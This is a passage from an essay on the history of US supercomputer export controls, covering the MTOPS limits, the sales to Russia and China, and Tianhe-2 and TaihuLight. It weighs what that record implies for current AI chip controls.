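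Americans and Indians drew different lessons from the episode. Another Cray sale to India fell through after the Cold War, and Gary Milhollin, who ran a group opposed to nuclear proliferation, welcomed this. "The fact that India had to develop its own supercomputer vindicates our policy," he said in a press report reprinted as *delayed delivery obsoleted sn1205 before delivery* (2021). He thought a control succeeded if it made the buyer spend years and money on a weaker machine.

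C-DAC's director, Vijay Bhatkar, was more worried about American sales than about American refusals to sell. When Cray returned to the Indian market, he said the Americans "don't want the supercomputer industry to develop here". Jensen Huang, a seller, makes the same argument about Huawei. C-DAC kept building faster machines after the imports resumed, but a state laboratory can survive lost sales more easily than a company can.

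### A speed limit that kept rising

From the early 1990s the United States measured computers in millions of theoretical operations per second, or MTOPS. For each processor, the formula adjusts the peak rate for the length of the numbers:

theoretical performance = R × (1/3 + W/96)

R is the rate in millions of operations a second and W is the number length in bits. A 64-bit operation counted in full and a 32-bit one as two-thirds. The rule then added up the scores of a computer's processors, usually at a discount. Like TPP, the measure was based only on the hardware, so a computer could score high even if it ran real programs badly.

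The limit was 195 MTOPS in 1992. The table shows the main later changes for the group of countries that included China, Russia and India, based on *High Performance Computers and Export Control Policy* (McLoughlin and Fergusson, 2006).

| Date of change | Limit for civilian buyers (MTOPS) | Limit for military buyers (MTOPS) |
|---|---|---|
| February 1994 | 1,500 | 1,500 |
| January 1996 | 7,000 | 2,000 |
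| July 1999 | 12,300 | 6,500 |
| August 2000 | 28,000 | 28,000 |
| January 2001 | 85,000 | 85,000 |

The limit rose 57-fold in seven years, doubling about every 14 months, but much of that increase only kept the rule from becoming stricter as computers improved. The speed of the top machine on the Top500 list, which ranks the world's fastest computers, rose about 40-fold between November 1993 and November 2000. Relative to that machine, the limit rose by only about 40%.

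### Why Washington raised it

The government relied heavily on Goodman, Wolcott and Burkhart (1995), in *Building on the Basics*, a Stanford University study that the Commerce and Defense departments had commissioned. Its lead author, Seymour Goodman, had also written the 1979 account of Soviet computing. The study argues that a speed limit makes sense only under three conditions:

- some important military work needs fast computers
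- a hostile country has the skills to do that work
- sellers and governments can actually control the machines.

Goodman and colleagues looked for a range of speeds that met these conditions. The lower end was the speed of the fastest computers that governments could no longer track, because manufacturers had sold so many through so many dealers and buyers could easily upgrade them. They put this speed at 4,000 to 5,000 MTOPS in mid-1995 and expected it to reach about 7,500 by 1997 and more than 16,000 by the end of the decade. The upper end depended on military needs. One group of weapons-design tasks needed at least about 7,000 MTOPS, and one group of battlefield tasks needed at least about 10,000. The 1996 limit of 7,000 for civilian buyers fell between the two ends, but Goodman and colleagues expected the gap between the ends to close within a year or two.

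The level rose so quickly because manufacturers had begun to build fast computers from ordinary processors. Buyers could also connect many cheap computers into a cluster. In 1996 a civilian buyer in China could order ten machines rated just under 7,000 MTOPS without a licence and link them into a system rated far above the limit.

The General Accounting Office (GAO), which audits the government for Congress, later concluded that clusters had made the rule ineffective. Its report *Export Controls* (2000) found that engineers had built clusters of about 70,000 MTOPS from freely available parts, when the limit for a single machine was 28,000. One of its examples was at a research centre in India. But scientists at the Los Alamos weapons laboratory told GAO that a cluster was harder to run than to build, because without a manufacturer's software people had to do much of the scheduling and data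 handling by hand.

AI chip controls have a similar weakness. Limiting each chip doesn't limit total computing power, and China bought about 1.5 million slow H20s. The MTOPS rule largely didn't address this problem. The 2022 rule addresses it by limiting connection speed, and the 2026 rule by limiting a data centre's combined computing power.

### What Russia and China bought

According to GAO's *Export Controls* (1998), American export licences for fast computers fell from 395 in fiscal 1995 to 42 in fiscal 1997 because most sales no longer needed one. Over the same period, exports of these computers to the group of countries that included China, Russia and India rose from 25 machines to 171.

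The looser rule may not explain most of that increase. Exports to close allies rose faster, from 231 machines to 2,398, although licences had probably been much less of an obstacle there. New computers were getting faster, so more of them exceeded the minimum speed at which the government counted them. The comparison is imperfect because the rules changed for allies too and that minimum rose from 1,500 to 2,000 MTOPS. Still, it suggests a before-and-after count of exports would greatly overstate the effect of the loosening.

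The computing power exported was also modest. GAO counted 77 machines exported to China in fiscal 1996 and 1997, with a combined rating of about 239,000 MTOPS. A good personal computer of 1998 was rated at about 408 MTOPS, so about 585 of them would have matched that combined rating. Personal computers linked by slow connections couldn't have done all the same work, but China acquired about 4.5 million low-end computers in 1998 alone.

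China's purchases then grew quickly. The Cox Committee, a committee of the US House of Representatives, investigated them, and its chapter on high performance computers (1999) estimates that China may have received 603 American machines since 1996. That total includes 434 that exporters had planned to ship in the first nine months of 1998. About 77% of the machines were rated below 4,000 MTOPS.

These imports displaced few Chinese or Russian computers. The Cox Committee found that China had no real industry of its own for making fast computers, and that Chinese engineers had built their few machines from American chips. *Export Controls* (GAO, 1998), another audit office report with that title, put two Chinese series at about 2,500 MTOPS each. China claimed 13,000 for its newest model, a figure US officials couldn't confirm. An Energy Department official said Russia had never built a computer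 faster than 2,000 MTOPS, and observers thought the country was 3 to 10 years behind the West.

Suppliers from other countries couldn't easily have replaced American ones either. American companies told GAO that they had lost no sales in these countries to foreign competitors, and the main Japanese and German makers faced similar export controls. American controls on single fast machines therefore still had some effect in 1998, even though clusters were beginning to weaken them.

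### Whether the machines helped weapons programmes

Some machines reached weapons laboratories. Russia's laboratory at Sarov, where Soviet scientists had designed the hydrogen bomb, illegally obtained 17 American computers, according to GAO (McLoughlin and Fergusson say 16). An IBM subsidiary pleaded guilty and paid an $8.5 million fine. After two years of negotiations, Russia agreed to move the computers to a new commercial computing centre in the same town. In 1997 a Sun Microsystems computer was found at a Chinese military research institute in Changsha and went back to the United States that November.

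These cases show that computers sold for civilian use could end up with the military, but not what the military gained from them. The Energy Department estimated in June 1998 that fast computers could help China's nuclear programme most, especially if a treaty banned all nuclear tests and simulations had to replace them. Russia would gain less because it had already done so many tests. A country building its first simple bomb needed nothing better than a personal computer.

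Test data mattered more than computer speed in this analysis. India and Pakistan tested nuclear weapons in May 1998, and the Energy Department thought the results might let them make better use of computers rated at 1,000 to 4,000 MTOPS. The same computer could therefore become much more useful to a weapons designer after a test.

The Cox Committee judged that China was using fast computers for nuclear weapons work, but admitted that it had little information about how. It said a complete three-dimensional simulation of a nuclear explosion needed a million MTOPS or more, about 100 times the speed of the fastest American machines sold to China. Those machines could still have helped with simpler simulations, although the committee called their exact value unclear. Johnston, Panofsky and colleagues attacked the committee's broader report in *The Cox Committee Report* (1999), but their chapters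 cover Chinese politics, nuclear secrets and missiles rather than computer exports.

None of these studies measured the effect of loosening the controls. GAO found that the government had raised the limit in 1996 without analysing the threat, and that the Stanford study gave no empirical evidence for its claim that the machines were uncontrollable. The Stanford team published a second study, Goodman, Wolcott and Homer (1998), *High-Performance Computing, National Security Applications, and Export Control Policy*. According to GAO, the team concluded that neither it nor the government knew enough to say which countries could use the machines productively for which military tasks. When the limit rose again in 2002, to 190,000 MTOPS, GAO's *Export Controls* (2002) still called for a more thorough analysis.

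Better data would have been hard to collect. China refused to let American officials check on exported computers until June 1998. Even then, an inspector could confirm that a machine was in the right building but not what it was calculating. The same problem affects licensed AI chips, but Chinese AI developers release models that anyone can test. Weapons laboratories release nothing comparable, so researchers have a much better chance of measuring how chips affect AI than how supercomputers affected bombs.

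### Tianhe-2 and Sunway TaihuLight

By 2013 China had the world's fastest computer, Tianhe-2. The National University of Defense Technology (NUDT), a military university in Changsha, had built it with 80,000 Intel processors. NUDT planned to roughly double the machine's speed with newer Intel accelerators in 2015, but the US government refused Intel a licence. In February 2015 BIS added NUDT and three supercomputing centres to the Entity List, saying it believed they used such machines for work on nuclear explosives.

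In June 2016 another Chinese computer, Sunway TaihuLight, took first place in the Top500 with 40,960 Chinese-designed processors. Many people concluded that the American refusal had pushed China into making its own chips in little more than a year.

The history of the chip doesn't support that conclusion. A different organisation built TaihuLight, using a line of Chinese processors that was already about ten years old. An earlier model powered the Sunway BlueLight supercomputer in 2011, when China could still buy Intel's processors. In January 2015 Fang Zheng and colleagues described the new chip's basic design, with a few managing cores and many small computing cores, in the *Journal of Computer Science and Technology*. They must have done that work before the Entity List decision and probably before Intel's licence problems began. It isn't clear how close the chip was to production at that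 point. The refusal may have brought the project more money or urgency, but it can't have started it.

TaihuLight was also weaker than its ranking suggests. The Top500 test has a computer solve a very large set of equations, which requires a lot of arithmetic for each piece of data it fetches from memory. A newer test, HPCG, spends much more of its time moving data, as many scientific programs do. The table gives the speeds in petaflops as of November 2016, five months after TaihuLight's launch.

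| | K computer (Japan, 2011) | Tianhe-2 (2013) | Sunway TaihuLight (2016) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Peak speed | 11.3 | 54.9 | 125.4 |
| Top500 test | 10.5 | 33.9 | 93.0 |
| HPCG | 0.60 | 0.58 | 0.37 |

TaihuLight had 11 times the peak speed of the five-year-old K computer but was slower on the HPCG benchmark, mostly because of its memory. Jack Dongarra, one of the compilers of the Top500, calculated in his *Report on the Sunway TaihuLight System* (2016) that the chip could do 22.4 calculations for every byte it fetched from memory, compared with 7.2 for Intel's newest accelerator. TaihuLight's arithmetic units were therefore idle much of the time because data didn't arrive fast enough.

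Skilled programmers could get useful scientific results from TaihuLight by rewriting their software for its chip, though this took much more effort than its ranking would lead one to expect. An atmospheric simulation reached about 8 petaflops, 6% of the machine's peak, and won the 2016 Gordon Bell Prize for supercomputing. An earthquake simulation reached nearly 19 petaflops and won the prize the next year.

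NUDT replaced the refused Intel chips with an accelerator of its own design, the Matrix-2000, and used it to upgrade Tianhe-2. The upgraded machine, which still contained older Intel processors, appeared in the Top500 in June 2018 at 61.4 petaflops, with a peak of about 100. The refusal seems to have delayed the upgrade by two to three years. The delay for China as a whole was shorter, because TaihuLight reached a similar peak speed about a year after the date NUDT had planned for its upgrade.

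China's first top-ranked supercomputer, Tianhe-1A in 2010, used Intel and Nvidia chips, and Tianhe-2 relied on Intel. Access to American processors probably brought China to first place in supercomputing years earlier than its own chips would have. The state still funded Chinese processors while it had this access.

### The cases side by side

| Case | Denied or released | Substitute or domestic alternative | Delay | Quality | Volume |
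|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| India, 1987 | Cray X-MP/24 denied | PARAM 8000 on British chips | About 4 years | Higher peak speed, probably no faster on real programs | 30 PARAM machines by the mid-1990s |
| Russia, 1996 | Faster American computers released | A few domestic machines | 3 to 10 years behind the West | At most 2,000 MTOPS | 28 American machines in two fiscal years |
| China, 1996 | Faster American computers released | A few machines built on American chips | Well behind, no firm estimate | About 2,500 MTOPS, with unconfirmed claims of 13,000 | Up to 603 American machines by late 1998 |
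| China, 2015 | Intel accelerators for Tianhe-2 denied | NUDT's Matrix-2000 | 2 to 3 years | Close to the planned peak speed | About 36,000 chips for one machine |

TaihuLight isn't in the table as a substitute because its developers had never depended on the refused chips.

Each of the two refusals delayed one machine by two to four years. That would be a very large delay in AI, where Chinese models trail American ones by months. But both estimates are for single projects, and each country was set back less than its project because India had a weaker Cray in the meantime and China had TaihuLight. We have no estimate of how much time the two releases saved buyers.

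The substitutes also required far fewer chips than AI does. TaihuLight needed about 41,000 processors, while Huawei may make about 1.5 million accelerators in 2026, and Chinese buyers want more. A government that needs one prestigious machine can pay for a factory process that ruins four chips out of five. At that rate, TaihuLight would have required making about 205,000 chips. Huawei would have to make 7.5 million to reach its 2026 output, and find memory for every working chip. Fewer than 2,000 H100s match TaihuLight's peak speed in 64-bit arithmetic. TaihuLight is good evidence that Chinese engineers could design a fast processor, but very weak evidence that Chinese factories can replace imported AI chips in bulk.

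### How famous cases distort the record

Writers remember India and TaihuLight because each story ends with an impressive machine. Suppose a government refuses computers to ten foreign laboratories. Two build substitutes and become famous, three buy something slower, and five drop their projects. A historian looking for examples twenty years later will easily find the two successes. If nobody recorded the other eight, it will seem that laboratories always respond to refusals by building substitutes, though only two of the ten did.

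Supporters of controls can make the opposite mistake by citing only the Soviet Union's poor copies of IBM computers, which are just as famous as TaihuLight, and concluding that denial always works. France's attempt to build a national computer industry ended less dramatically and comes up less often in this debate. Governments also tend to refuse computers to countries with ambitious weapons programmes and capable engineers, and such countries are more likely than most to build a substitute.

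A better study would start from a complete list of refusals and follow every buyer, whatever happened next. The licence records of the 1990s would be a good starting point. In fiscal 1995 the Commerce Department received 459 applications to export fast computers, approved 395 and denied one. In fiscal 1997 it received 125, approved 42 and denied six. Exporters withdrew the other 140 applications from those two years, some perhaps because they no longer needed a licence and others because they expected a refusal. Tracing what those buyers did instead would show much more about the usual effect of a control than another account of TaihuLight.
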